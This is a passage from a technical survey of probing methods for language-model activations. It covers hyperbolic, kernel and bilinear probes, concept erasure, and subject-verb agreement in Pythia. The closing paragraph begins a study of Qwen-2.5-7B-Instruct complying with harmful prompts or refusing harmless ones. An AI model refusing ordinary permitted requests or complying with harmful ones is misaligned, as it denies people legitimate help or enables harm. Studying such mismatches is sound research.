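*Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (Chen, Fu et al., 2021) also matches distances, but in hyperbolic space, where the volume of a ball grows exponentially with its radius, much as the number of nodes in a branching tree grows with its depth. The probe reduces each activation to 64 numbers, maps the result into a hyperbolic ball, applies a second learned matrix there and measures squared hyperbolic distances. On layer 16 of BERT-large, it reached a UUAS of 85.9, compared with 81.7 for the Euclidean probe. The advantage was larger for long sentences.

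Chen and colleagues argue that the extra points do not come from a more capable probe. On ELMo word vectors without context, the hyperbolic probe scored 25.8 and the Euclidean one 26.8. This is a sensible control, but in their main comparison they leave out the untrained recurrent layer, the strongest baseline in Hewitt and Manning's study.

They also suggest that Euclidean probes underestimate BERT because Euclidean space is poorly suited to trees. That holds for ordinary distances, but both probes use squared distances, which can fit any tree exactly in Euclidean space with enough dimensions. Changing the distance function also changes which errors the loss penalizes most. In *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, changing only the objective shifted English UUAS by 11.1 points, so a gain of 4.2 points is weak evidence that BERT's geometry is hyperbolic. Any gain from kernel versions of the probe,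 which use a different nonlinear distance, could likewise come from the change in how errors are penalized rather than from BERT's geometry.

### Sentences made of nonsense words

A probe may also find the right tree by using what words mean. In a sentence containing "chef", "food" and "cooked", a reader can guess who did what without using grammar. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell tested this with sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". They trained probes on 9,444 ordinary English sentences, then replaced words in the test sentences with invented ones that had the same part of speech and matching endings, leaving the trees unchanged. A probe that relied only on syntax should have done equally well on the original and altered test sentences.

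Both kinds of probe they tested did worse on the nonsense sentences. For the structural probe, they compared each model with a baseline that always predicts the most common tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline in distance correlation fell from 0.078 on ordinary sentences to 0.037 on nonsense ones. The lead of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the 0.584 for a baseline that links each word to the next.

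The other probe, which used the tree-based objective from *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, lost an average of 15.4 UUAS points across the three models. With BERT, it still beat a baseline of static word vectors with position information by 20.4 points, so a good deal of its success did not depend on familiar words.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes partly rely on meaning and that earlier work may have overestimated how much syntax BERT encodes. They do not claim that BERT encodes no syntax, since the drop could reflect a weakness of the probes. They recommend also training probes on nonsense sentences, which they could not do because they had too few invented words.

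The network may also have contributed to the drop, since it had probably never encountered these words and its activations for them may carry less grammatical information. The treatment of split words could add to this. Tokenizers are more likely to split invented words than familiar ones, and Hall Maudslay and Cotterell represent a split word by its first piece alone, whereas Hewitt and Manning average the pieces. The experiment shows that the probes' scores depend on familiar vocabulary, but it cannot separate the use of meaning from these other effects.

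### Local links and global distances

Hewitt and Manning propose that BERT's activations reflect the distance in the parse tree between every pair of words, which is a stronger claim than that BERT stores each word's parent. A high UUAS alone cannot support the stronger claim. Suppose each activation contains a code for the word's own position and another for its parent's position, where the codes for different positions are perpendicular unit vectors. The root has no parent code. B can then be chosen to output twice the word's own code plus its parent's code.

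| Pair of words | Squared distance after B |
|---|---|
| Parent and child | 5 if the parent is the root, otherwise 6 |
| Two children of the same parent | 8 |
| Any other pair | 9 if one word is the root, otherwise 10 |

If linked words are closer together than all other pairs, the minimum spanning tree is correct and UUAS is 100%, even if words three links apart are as far from each other as words ten links apart. In that case, the activations encode only local links, and the spanning-tree algorithm assembles them into a tree. Evidence for global distances therefore has to come from the distance correlation, which was 0.87 for layer 16 of BERT-large.

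The example also shows that a network can store the complete tree and still have a poor distance correlation. A bilinear probe could read each word's parent from these codes by matching the word's parent code with another word's position code. Hewitt and Manning accept that other probes would parse better, since their probe tests only the strict hypothesis about distances.

A low score can also reflect the treebank's conventions. For example, grammarians disagree about whether a preposition is the parent of its noun or the reverse, and the choice changes many tree distances. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that ELMo and BERT scored higher with the Universal Dependencies annotation scheme than with its surface-syntactic alternative in most languages.

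Even a high distance correlation does not show that the network uses the distances. Testing that requires intervening on the activations, as Dawes and colleagues did in Qwen models.

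## Kernel probes and the kernelized structural probe

The structural probe measures the distance between two words after a linear map B. White and colleagues replaced this distance with nonlinear ones that add no parameters. Their best probe recovered more of the syntax tree than the linear version in all six languages they tested. Because of how a kernel produces a distance, however, the ordinary structural probe can find every tree that their best probe finds. The scores therefore do not support their suggestion that BERT encodes some of its syntax nonlinearly.

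### The kernel trick

One way to make a probe nonlinear is to transform the activation h into a longer vector Φ(h) and apply a linear probe to Φ(h). For example, if Φ(h) contains all squares and products of the coordinates of h, the probe's score θᵀΦ(h) is quadratic in h. Φ(h) may be too large to compute, but many training methods need only the inner products between these vectors. A kernel k(x, y) = Φ(x)ᵀΦ(y) gives these inner products without constructing the vectors.

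Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, give the example of a polynomial kernel of degree two, which turns two coordinates into six features. With the simplest settings,

(xᵀy + 1)² = x₁²y₁² + x₂²y₂² + 2x₁x₂y₁y₂ + 2x₁y₁ + 2x₂y₂ + 1.

For two-dimensional x and y, the kernel (x·y + 1)² equals the inner product of (x₁², x₂², √2x₁x₂, √2x₁, √2x₂, 1) and the corresponding vector for y. At d = 4096, these expanded vectors have 8,394,753 entries each, but computing the kernel still takes only one inner product of length 4,096, an addition and a squaring.

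Training can avoid Φ too. If the loss penalizes the length of θ, any part of θ perpendicular to every training vector Φ(hᵢ) increases the penalty without changing any training score. The best θ is therefore a weighted sum Σᵢ αᵢΦ(hᵢ), and the score becomes Σᵢ αᵢk(hᵢ, h). Kernel ridge regression minimizes the squared error plus λ‖θ‖², which gives α = (K + λI)⁻¹y, where y contains the training labels and K contains the kernel values for all pairs of training examples.

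The RBF kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²) corresponds to infinitely many features. It equals 1 when x = y and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. With σ = 1 and the four cases at (±1, ±1), a probe can solve the equality task by giving the two equal cases a coefficient of +1 and the two unequal ones −1. The score at (1, 1) is 1 + e⁻⁴ − 2e⁻², or about 0.75. By symmetry, it is also about 0.75 at (−1, −1) and about −0.75 at the other two points.

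An RBF probe can also memorize its training labels. Its matrix K is invertible whenever the training activations all differ, so with λ = 0 the probe fits any labels exactly, even random ones. The bandwidth and the penalty therefore limit the probe more than its number of coefficients does. Storing K also takes a lot of memory, about 30 gigabytes for the 86,800 training prompts in WildGuardMix (7.5 billion entries at four bytes each). Ravfogel and colleagues use the Nyström method, which approximates K with a lower-rank matrix and so gives each example a feature vector of manageable length, 1,024 in their case.

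### From similarity to distance

Expanding the squared distance between two transformed vectors leaves only inner products, so a kernel is enough to compute it:

‖Φ(x) − Φ(y)‖² = k(x, x) − 2k(x, y) + k(y, y).

White and colleagues apply this formula to u = Bx and v = By, the mapped activations of two words. They try four kernels.

| Kernel | k(u, v) | Settings | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
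| Linear | uᵀv | none | ‖u − v‖² |
| Polynomial | (uᵀv + c)ᵖ | c, p | For p = 2: ‖u‖⁴ + ‖v‖⁴ − 2(uᵀv)² + 2c‖u − v‖² |
| Sigmoid | tanh(a·uᵀv + b) | a, b | tanh(a‖u‖² + b) − 2tanh(a·uᵀv + b) + tanh(a‖v‖² + b) |
| RBF | exp(−‖u − v‖²/2σ²) | σ | 2 − 2exp(−‖u − v‖²/2σ²) |

The linear kernel gives the ordinary structural probe. In all four cases, only B is trained, so the parameter count is the same.

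The sigmoid kernel does not always produce a distance. White and colleagues restrict a and b to positive values, which they believe guarantees a distance. But with a = b = 1 and one-dimensional projections u = 1 and v = 3, the formula for squared distance gives tanh 2 − 2 tanh 4 + tanh 10, which is about −0.035. A squared distance can't be negative, so poor results with this kernel are weak evidence about nonlinear structure in BERT.

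### Scores in six languages

White and colleagues probed the last layer of multilingual BERT. For each language, they took up to 12,000 sentences from the Universal Dependencies treebanks and split them 80/10/10 into training, development and test sets. They also tried adding one of two penalties to the loss. The first is the trace norm of BᵀB, which equals the sum of the squared entries of B and so amounts to ordinary weight decay. The second is the sum of the squared entries of BᵀB, which penalizes the strongest directions of B more heavily. The table gives the percentage of correct links (UUAS).

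| Kernel | Basque | English | Finnish | Korean | Tamil | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 58.39 | 57.96 | 59.90 | 68.63 | 48.52 | 58.87 |
| Polynomial | 50.10 | 59.67 | 57.12 | 67.58 | 54.43 | 55.29 |
| Sigmoid | 43.14 | 41.62 | 53.14 | 44.48 | 44.30 | 51.77 |
| RBF | 60.99 | 62.77 | 63.08 | 71.87 | 56.96 | 61.67 |
| RBF lead over linear | 2.60 | 4.81 | 3.18 | 3.24 | 8.44 | 2.80 |

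The RBF probe's lead is statistically significant in every language. The polynomial probe beats the linear one only in English and Tamil, and the sigmoid probe never does. White and colleagues infer that nonlinearity alone does not help and that the specific form of the RBF kernel must matter.

However, the RBF probe has the best distance correlation, a measure that compares the predicted and true rankings of distances, only in Basque and Turkish. In English, its correlation is 0.721, compared with 0.738 for the linear probe and 0.764 for the polynomial one. So the RBF probe is better at finding neighbours in the tree, but not consistently better at ranking all the distances.

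### Why the RBF probe finds no new trees

The following argument comes from the formulas. White and colleagues note that the RBF distance closely resembles the linear one, but they do not draw this conclusion from it.

Let r = ‖Bx − By‖ be the ordinary distance between two words after the map B. The squared RBF distance is 2 − 2exp(−r²/2σ²), which increases with r, so for the same B, both distances rank word pairs in the same order. Prim's algorithm builds the minimum spanning tree using only comparisons between distances, so both distances give the same tree. The distance correlation uses only rankings, so it is also the same. Changing σ adds nothing, because dividing B by σ has the same effect.

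The linear structural probe can therefore find every tree that the RBF probe can. If White and colleagues had used the matrix B from their trained English RBF probe with ordinary distances, they would have scored 62.77 instead of 57.96, unless some words were so far apart that rounding made their RBF distances equal. The higher score shows that training with the RBF distance selected a better linear map, which is evidence that the linear baseline's score understates how much syntax a linear map can extract.

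The argument does not cover the polynomial kernel, because its distance also depends on the lengths of u and v. Suppose three words have the one-dimensional activations −1, 0 and 1. A linear structural probe can only stretch or shrink this line, so it always links the middle word to the other two. With p = 2, c = 0 and B = 1, the polynomial distance is |u² − v²|. The words at −1 and 1 are at distance 0, so the tree links them directly. A gain from this kernel could therefore come from structure that the linear probe cannot use.

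The polynomial probe's lower scores in four languages do not rule out such structure. When c is positive, making B small makes 2c‖u − v‖² the dominant term in the probe's distance, so it can come arbitrarily close to the linear probe's ranking. The lower scores must then come from training or overfitting.

### How the distance changes training

White and colleagues suggest a reason for the RBF probe's mixed results that also explains why training produces a different B. The table lists the RBF distance with σ = 1 for three ordinary distances, and the last column shows how quickly the RBF distance grows at each point.

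| Ordinary distance r | Squared distance r² | RBF distance | Growth per unit of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.32 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.41 | 0.001 |

The RBF distance stays below √2, and its square stays below 2. Many pairs of words in a sentence are more than two links apart, so the probe cannot match their true distances with any B. For linked words, the distance reaches the correct value of 1 at r ≈ 1.18. For all other pairs, the loss falls as the words move apart, but it barely changes once they are far apart. Training therefore concentrates on whether two words are linked, which is what UUAS measures.

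With squared distances, by contrast, distant pairs strongly influence B. For example, if a pair is six links apart and the probe places the words at r = 4, the error is 10 and its slope is 8. A map with limited rank may have to fit some links less accurately to reduce these large errors.

The parser from *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* supports this explanation. It differs from the structural probe only in its objective, yet it showed a similar trade-off. Its UUAS gain in English was more than twice the RBF probe's lead. One could test the explanation directly by training the linear structural probe with a loss that levels off for distant words. If that probe matched the RBF probe, the kernel would be unnecessary.

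The paper also leaves unclear whether the comparison with the baseline was fair. It attributes the improvement to the RBF kernel "in conjunction with regularization" but does not say whether the linear probe was also regularized. The original structural probe's loss has no penalty term. If only the kernel probes were regularized, some of their improvement could come from reduced overfitting.

It is also unclear whether the baseline used squared distances, as the original structural probe did. The formulas in White and colleagues' paper use ordinary distances, which give a constant slope with respect to r. But their discussion describes a slope that grows with distance, as it would with squared distances. Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better, so using ordinary ones would probably have weakened the baseline.

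### The resemblance to attention

White and colleagues suggest that the RBF kernel works well because it resembles BERT's attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens. The attention weight between one token with query vector Qy and another with key vector Kx is proportional to exp((Kx)ᵀ(Qy)/√d₂), where d₂ is the dimension of both vectors. If Bx and By are unit vectors, the RBF kernel with σ² = √d₂ equals a constant times exp((Bx)ᵀ(By)/√d₂), which has the same form.

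If the vectors had length 1, as assumed, attention would be nearly uniform. In BERT-base, d₂ is 64, so the exponent would lie between −1/8 and 1/8, and no token could receive more than about 1.28 times the weight of another. The RBF distance also could not exceed 0.67, so it could not match even the distance of 1 between linked words. Longer vectors would avoid both problems, and the resemblance only requires all the vectors to have equal length. But nothing in the probe's training makes the lengths equal.

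Attention also uses two different maps, K and Q, whereas the probe uses B for both words. The probe's similarity is therefore the same in both directions, while a word can attend strongly to its grammatical parent without the parent attending to it. White and colleagues also probe activations from BERT's last layer, which no later attention layer reads. They argue that skip connections carry most information from layer to layer with little change, so the last layer should have much the same geometry as earlier ones. This is plausible, but they did not repeat the comparison at other layers to test it.

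Even if the resemblance were exact, it would not favour the RBF probe over the linear one. When all mapped vectors have length ρ, the squared distance is ‖Bx − By‖² = 2ρ² − 2(Bx)ᵀ(By). The linear structural probe then depends on the same inner product as attention and ranks word pairs the same way.

### Equal parameter counts

A kernel probe can have a different capacity from a linear probe with the same number of parameters, because parameter count does not determine capacity. A standard example is the rule that labels a number x "yes" when sin(ωx) is positive. Its only parameter is ω, but for any n, there is a set of n points that it can label in every possible way. White and colleagues' linear, polynomial and RBF probes all have the same matrix B, but only the polynomial one can produce trees that the linear one cannot.

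The count also leaves out the settings c, p, a, b and σ, as well as the choice of penalty and its strength. If researchers try more combinations of these for the kernel probes than for the baseline, the kernel probes get an advantage from the extra tuning. Comparing the probes' scores on randomly generated trees, as Limisiewicz and Mareček did for orthogonal probes, would measure more directly how much each probe can memorize.

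### An attempt to reproduce the result

Pal and Pawar could not reproduce the nonlinear probes on English BERT because they found the paper's description of the distance unclear. They designed their own version, which applies a nonlinear function φ to each word separately and measures ‖φ(Bx) − φ(By)‖. Their polynomial function squares each coordinate of Bx, and their sigmoid function takes the hyperbolic tangent of each coordinate. They trained the probes on the English Web Treebank. When a word was split into pieces, they averaged the activations of the pieces.

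At the last layer of BERT-base, the RBF version had a UUAS of 69.71, compared with 66.65 for the linear probe. On BERT-large, the scores were 60.77 and 60.10. Pal and Pawar do not report repeated runs or significance tests, so the lead of 0.67 points on BERT-large may be noise.

Their RBF formula is also puzzling because, as printed, φ(Bx) = exp(−‖Bx‖²/2σ²) is a single number. All the words in a sentence would then lie on a line, and the minimum spanning tree would be an unbranched chain. A verb in a chain cannot have three dependents, so a score near 70 would be surprising. Their other two functions act on each coordinate separately, and their code probably applies the exponential that way too.

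In that case, the same-tree argument does not apply. Coordinates of 2 and −2 would give the same value, so words that are far apart after the linear map could coincide after the nonlinear step. The probe could find trees that the linear one cannot, and its lead on BERT-base could reflect nonlinear structure. But it differs from White and colleagues' RBF probe, so its results neither confirm nor contradict theirs.

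Pal and Pawar also compare the probes using diagrams of example sentences. The diagrams show the "strength" of each predicted link, defined as the predicted distance divided by the true tree distance. For a correct link, the true distance is 1, so a higher strength only means that the probe places the two words further apart. The diagrams therefore do not support their claim that the RBF probe is more confident about correct links.

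### Kernel probes that remain linear

Kernels are also useful for classifying single activations, sometimes for reasons unrelated to nonlinearity. Wang, Ku and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing*, use a kernel to measure how much confidence a probe's predictions warrant. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, in which a kernel determines how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. Fitting the probe to labelled examples gives a distribution over classifiers instead of a single one.

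Their kernel is the cosine of the angle between two activations after each has gained an extra coordinate equal to 1, multiplied by a constant. It corresponds to a score of the form

(wᵀh + c)/√(‖h‖² + 1).

(The paper's formulas omit the square on ‖h‖, but without it the kernel would not meet a condition stated in the paper.) The denominator is always positive, so the boundary between "yes" and "no" is still a hyperplane. Like a linear probe, this kernel probe cannot solve the equality task.

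Wang and colleagues tested it on image classifiers trained on pictures of simple coloured shapes. It had about the same AUROC as a linear probe and needed as few as ten labelled examples for some concepts, but it estimated uncertainty better. When they randomly flipped the labels of half the positive examples, its predictions gathered around 50%, as they should. An ensemble of 100 linear probes, each trained on a random resample of the data, gave extreme predictions once it had eight or more examples.

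The probe can also distinguish between two reasons for being unsure. It gave an olive a 57% chance of being a fruit, because the category is vague, but with high certainty about that figure. It gave an olive on a tree a 91% chance of being a "blicket", an invented word illustrated by an olive in a martini glass, but with much lower certainty. A linear probe outputs only a single probability, so it cannot show this difference.

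### Learning the kernel on language models

With a fixed RBF kernel, every direction in the activation contributes equally to the distance, including directions unrelated to the property. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, address this with recursive feature machines, which learn the distance from the data. Their kernel is exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z))/L), where M is a d × d matrix and L is the bandwidth. They begin with M equal to the identity matrix and fit the probe by kernel regression. They then compute the gradient of the probe's score at each training activation and set M to the average outer product of each gradient with itself, so directions that strongly affect the score count more in the next round.

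The table compares this probe with two linear probes on the last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B. Scores are F1 in percent for the best single layer. The first four tasks concern hallucinations, and the others concern harmful requests, toxicity and false statements.

| Dataset | Learned kernel | Linear regression | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 91.7 | 92.2 | 92.7 |
| HaluEval, general | 66.9 | 61.7 | 24.4 |
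| FAVA | 61.4 | 60.3 | 23.5 |
| HaluEval-Wild | 67.4 | 65.1 | 65.8 |
| AgentHarm | 81.4 | 78.3 | 56.4 |
| ToxicChat | 56.6 | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| TruthGen | 88.1 | 88.7 | 87.2 |

The kernel probe is best on four of the seven datasets, but its leads on FAVA and HaluEval-Wild are smaller than the variation between data splits. It trails linear regression by 8.2 points on ToxicChat, where it also loses on the two other models tested. Its largest gain is on AgentHarm with Llama-3.3-70B, where it scores 85.0, compared with 73.1 for the better linear probe.

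On FAVA, AgentHarm and HaluEval's general task, the two linear methods differ from each other far more than the kernel probe differs from the better of them. The gap is largest on HaluEval's general task, where linear regression leads logistic regression by 37.3 points, although both can produce the same decision boundaries. That difference must come from the loss, the regularization or the decision threshold, and F1 is sensitive to that threshold. The same factors could explain a kernel probe's five-point lead.

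Beaglehole and colleagues take the main eigenvectors of M as directions for the concept, and add the top one to the model's activations to steer its output. They regard the success of this method as evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, rather than arguing for nonlinear encoding. The kernel then helps find useful linear directions, much as the RBF distance helped White and colleagues find a better B. According to MIT News, the study appeared in *Science* in February 2026.

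*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) uses the same procedure to find steering directions. It chooses the bandwidth, penalty strength and number of rounds by grid search. Comparisons with linear probes need an equally thorough search over the linear probes' settings.

### Removing a concept in kernel space

Comparing the accuracies of linear and nonlinear probes cannot reveal nonlinear information when the linear probe is already nearly perfect. Ravfogel and colleagues instead remove the linear information and check what remains. They study GloVe vectors, which represent words without context, and label the words as male-biased or female-biased. Before any removal, probes with every kernel, including the linear one, predicted the label with more than 99% accuracy.

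The method sets two components against each other. One removes a direction from the kernel's feature space, and the other trains a classifier to predict gender from what is left. A network with two hidden layers then learns to produce ordinary word vectors that match the altered features. The table gives the percent accuracy of new classifiers trained on these vectors, averaged over several settings of the kernel used for the removal. Chance accuracy is about 50%.

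| Kernel used for removal | Same kernel, same settings | Polynomial, other settings | RBF, other settings | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54 | 98 | 96 | 97 |
| Polynomial | 59 | 98 | 96 | 97 |
| RBF | 69 | 98 | 96 | 97 |
| Laplace | 75 | 98 | 96 | 97 |
| Sigmoid | 49 | 98 | 93 | 97 |

After linear removal of gender information, a linear classifier was close to chance, but a polynomial one still reached 98%. This is better evidence of nonlinear information than a higher polynomial score on the original vectors would be, because almost no linearly usable information remained. It isn't conclusive, because the network that produces the altered vectors receives the original ones and may leave traces of gender in its errors.

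Removing a concept with a polynomial kernel did not even protect against another polynomial kernel with different settings. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain that such methods block only linear classifiers in one kernel's feature space. A nonlinear function of the same features can still recover the concept, for instance when the classes differ only in the spread of those features.

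Akbari and colleagues therefore train an encoder to reduce the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, a measure of dependence between the activation and the label. It sums the squared strengths of all the correlations between smooth functions of the activation and smooth functions of the label. With a suitable kernel, such as the RBF kernel, it is zero only when the activation and the label are statistically independent, in which case no probe can beat chance.

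They tested the encoded activations with several nonlinear classifiers and reported the most successful one. On three datasets with fine-tuned BERT, their method brought this classifier close to chance, while the best earlier method left it 12 to 14 points above. One earlier method, from *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2023), builds its kernel from the concept labels and pushes examples with similar labels apart. The guarantee of independence does not fully hold in practice, because training reduces an estimate computed from a finite sample, so the evidence that the concept is gone still comes from the classifiers they tried.

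### Interpreting a kernel probe's result

When an RBF probe on single activations beats a linear one, the bandwidth σ can help explain why. With a small σ, the probe mostly looks up the labels of the nearest training examples. Its success then means that activations with the same label lie close together, which may happen because they come from similar texts. With a large σ, the kernel changes slowly and behaves much like a low-degree polynomial. If the gain persists at large σ, a quadratic probe may reproduce it and show which directions interact.

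Researchers should check a kernel distance probe's formula before running experiments with it. If the kernel distance always increases with the linear distance, as it does in White and colleagues' RBF probe, an improvement in UUAS or distance correlation cannot show that the tree is encoded nonlinearly.

A kernel probe's failure may reflect the kernel more than the activations. In Ravfogel and colleagues' experiments, a probe with a sigmoid kernel could predict gender, but its accuracy fell to 49% after linear removal of gender information. A network with one hidden layer reached 97% on the same vectors.

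## Bilinear probes for relations between two tokens

A bilinear probe gives two words with activations x and y the score xᵀWy. Exchanging x and y generally changes this score, so the probe can identify which of two linked words is the grammatical parent. The distance probes in the last two sections cannot do this because they give the same distance in either order.

### Why a linear probe gives every word the same parent

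A linear probe can also take two activations if we join them into one vector of length 2d. Let y be the activation of the word whose parent we want and x the activation of a candidate parent. The score is then

s(x, y) = aᵀx + bᵀy + c.

To choose a parent for y, the probe compares this score across the candidates in the sentence. Since bᵀy + c is the same for every candidate, only aᵀx affects the choice. But aᵀx does not depend on y, so the probe ranks the candidates in the same order for every word.

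In "The old dog chased a small cat", the root is "chased", which is the parent of "dog" and "cat". "Dog" is the parent of "the" and "old", and "cat" is the parent of "a" and "small". If the probe ranks "dog" first, it predicts "dog" as the parent of every other word, which is correct for "the" and "old". If it also ranks "chased" second, it gets the parent of "dog" right too, because a word cannot be its own parent. Three of the six parents are then correct, which is the most any ranking can achieve.

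In the equality task, a linear probe could work if the network stored the comparison of two features along a separate direction. Here, nothing the network stores in x can help, because the probe computes the same number aᵀx from x for every y.

### Rank as a number of matching channels

In the bilinear score xᵀ(Wy), the vector Wy acts as a set of weights on x. Each word y therefore has its own linear probe for scoring the candidates x, which removes the problem.

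If W has rank r, the score is a sum of r products:

xᵀWy = (p₁ᵀx)(q₁ᵀy) + … + (p_rᵀx)(q_rᵀy).

Each product is a channel in which one property of the candidate has to match one property of the word. Suppose that in the first channel p₁ᵀx is 1 for nouns and q₁ᵀy is 1 for determiners and adjectives, while in the second p₂ᵀx is 1 for verbs and q₂ᵀy is 1 for nouns. All other values are 0. The probe then correctly chooses "chased" as the parent of "dog" and "cat". However, "dog" and "cat" both score 1 as the parent of "the", because the channels distinguish candidates only by part of speech.

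The probe can use position to break the tie. Suppose the network represents 20 positions as angles 18 degrees apart, and each word's activation contains both its own angle and its parent's. Two more channels can then compute the cosine of the difference between a candidate's own angle and the parent angle stored in y. The correct parent scores highest, at 1, but the words next to it score 0.95. With more channels, the probe could separate the positions by a wider margin.

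### Direction

If W is symmetric, xᵀWy equals yᵀWx, so the probe gives "dog is the parent of the" and "the is the parent of dog" the same score. Given a single pair of words, it cannot tell parent from child. (Comparing several candidates can still reveal the direction in special cases, for instance if links closer to the root always score higher. Each word's highest-scoring link is then the one to its parent.)

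Any W is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part. The antisymmetric part contributes nothing in a quadratic probe on one activation. In a bilinear probe, its contribution changes sign when the two words are swapped, so this part distinguishes parent from child.

### Biaffine scores

A biaffine score adds a linear term for each activation and a constant:

xᵀWy + uᵀx + vᵀy + c.

The biaffine score xᵀWy + uᵀx + vᵀy + c is equivalent to a bilinear score on activations that each have an extra coordinate equal to 1. When the probe chooses among candidates x for a fixed word y, vᵀy and c are the same for every candidate and do not affect the choice, but uᵀx can. Hewitt and Liang's bilinear parser lacked the uᵀx term.

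The extra terms also matter for yes-or-no questions. Suppose x = (a + 1)p and y = (b + 1)q, where a and b are the grammatical numbers of a subject and a verb, +1 for singular and −1 for plural. If either word is plural, its activation is zero, and so is every bilinear score. A bilinear probe therefore cannot distinguish two plural words, which agree, from a singular and a plural word, which do not. A biaffine probe can, because its extra terms let it subtract p from x and q from y. This leaves ap and bq, whose bilinear score is proportional to ab, which is +1 when the words agree and −1 when they do not.

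More generally, shifting the activations by a vector m turns xᵀWy into xᵀWy + mᵀWy + xᵀWm + mᵀWm, which is biaffine. The biaffine family is therefore closed under affine maps, but the bilinear family only under invertible linear ones. Centring the activations before training a bilinear probe partly removes this difference, but the probe still needs a term that depends on the candidate alone.

### The likeness to attention

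Attention compares the query Qy of one token with the key Kx of another. The score is

(Kx)ᵀ(Qy)/√d₂ = xᵀ(KᵀQ/√d₂)y,

where d₂ is the length of the query. This is a bilinear score with W = KᵀQ/√d₂, whose rank is at most d₂. A softmax over the candidates follows, as it does when a probe chooses a parent. One attention head could therefore make the same choices as a bilinear probe of rank d₂ or less.

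Their resemblance to attention makes bilinear probes a natural choice for relations, because a network can use anything they detect in a single attention step. The resemblance does not show that the network does so, since researchers fit the probe's matrix W to labels, and no attention head need contain a similar matrix. In models that write text from left to right, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, while a probe may compare tokens in either order.

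### Subject-verb agreement in Pythia

Lee and Kondor tested whether probes can detect number agreement between a subject and a verb in three Pythia models. They applied their 30 linear probes for simple grammatical properties, such as number, to each word, which gave 60 scores per pair. They then trained further probes to predict agreement from these scores. For comparison, they trained probes directly on the two words' raw activations.

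The subject and the verb always came from different sentences, so that a probe could not use the sentence as a clue. The network therefore never processed the two words together and cannot have compared them, so a successful probe must make the comparison itself.

The table gives AUROC for each type of probe.

| Model | Linear, raw activations | "Bilinear", raw activations | Linear, 60 scores | Full quadratic, 60 scores | CP rank one, 60 scores |
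|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.639 | 0.694 | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.636 | 0.723 | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

The CP-rank-one probe adds one product of two linear scores to a linear probe. It can multiply the subject's grammatical number by the verb's, which is all the task requires. It outperforms the linear probe on the same scores by 16.8 to 20.0 points.

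The full quadratic probe can represent any CP rank-one probe, yet it scores about eight points lower because it overfits. It uses 1,830 products of scores but was trained on only 4,000 pairs, and its AUROC on those pairs is at least 0.995. The CP rank-one probe has 184 parameters, and its AUROC falls by at most 2.9 points between training and test pairs. Lee and Kondor used one fixed penalty strength for the full quadratic probe, and a stronger penalty might have narrowed the gap.

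Any weighted sum of the 60 scores is also a weighted sum of the raw coordinates. The linear probe on raw activations can therefore compute anything the linear probe on scores can, but it does 6 to 12 points worse. The 30 grammatical probes had already used labels for number to find the relevant directions, while the raw probe had to find them from agreement labels alone.

The low scores of the raw "bilinear" probe are harder to interpret. Lee and Kondor report that the two kinds of raw probe score 20 to 32 points below CP rank one, and the bilinear one alone scores 20 to 24 points below. Poor estimation may again be the reason. But in a closely related experiment on Pythia-410m, they define this probe as logistic regression on both activations and the products x₁y₁, x₂y₂ and so on. These products correspond to a diagonal W. Multiplying one direction in x by another in y requires W = pqᵀ,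 which is diagonal only if p and q lie along the same coordinate axis. Whether W is diagonal also depends on the choice of coordinates, so this probe fails Lee and Kondor's own criterion for a probe family.

If the main experiment used the same definition, its bilinear probe may have been unable to represent the required product. A fairer test would train a low-rank W on the raw activations. In the related experiment, the diagonal probe had 3,072 inputs and a balanced accuracy of 0.730. A probe with only nine inputs (three number scores for each word and their products) reached 0.863, and even a fixed rule that compared thresholded scores reached 0.805.

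### Why the linear probe beats chance

When all four combinations of two binary features are equally common, a linear probe for equality has an AUROC of 0.5. The linear probes on the 60 scores reach 0.733 to 0.755, probably because singular words are more common than plural ones.

Suppose a linear probe scores each singular word +1 and each plural word −1, then adds the two scores. A pair of singular words gets 2, a mixed pair 0 and a pair of plural words −2. Every singular pair then ranks above every mixed pair, and every plural pair ranks below, so the AUROC equals the share of agreeing pairs that are singular. If grammatical number were perfectly readable, a share of about three quarters would produce the observed values. With noisy scores, the share would have to be somewhat higher. Lee and Kondor sampled equal numbers of agreeing and disagreeing pairs, but that does not balance singular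 and plural within each group.

This would also explain why the linear probe gains only 2.2 points from the smallest model to the largest, while the CP rank-one probe gains 5.4. The dataset limits how well the linear probe can do, even with better activations. Sampling all four combinations equally often would test this explanation, since the linear probe should then fall to about 0.5.

An uneven mix of examples probably affected the results on a second task too. Lee and Kondor reversed the agreement label whenever the verb was in the past tense. The correct answer then depends on the product of three features (the subject's number, the verb's number and the tense), so a probe of degree two should not be able to compute it. The CP rank-one probe still reached about 0.80 in all three models, compared with 0.61 to 0.64 for the linear probe. If most verbs were not in the past tense, the new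 label would usually match ordinary agreement, which a product of two features can detect.

### Risky prompts and refusals

The same method works when the two activations come from a prompt and its response. Lee and Kondor looked for mismatches between the risk of a prompt and the model's refusal, where Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct either complied with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. They ran 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts under two system prompts, one strict and one that asked only for helpfulness, which gave 2,000 examples.

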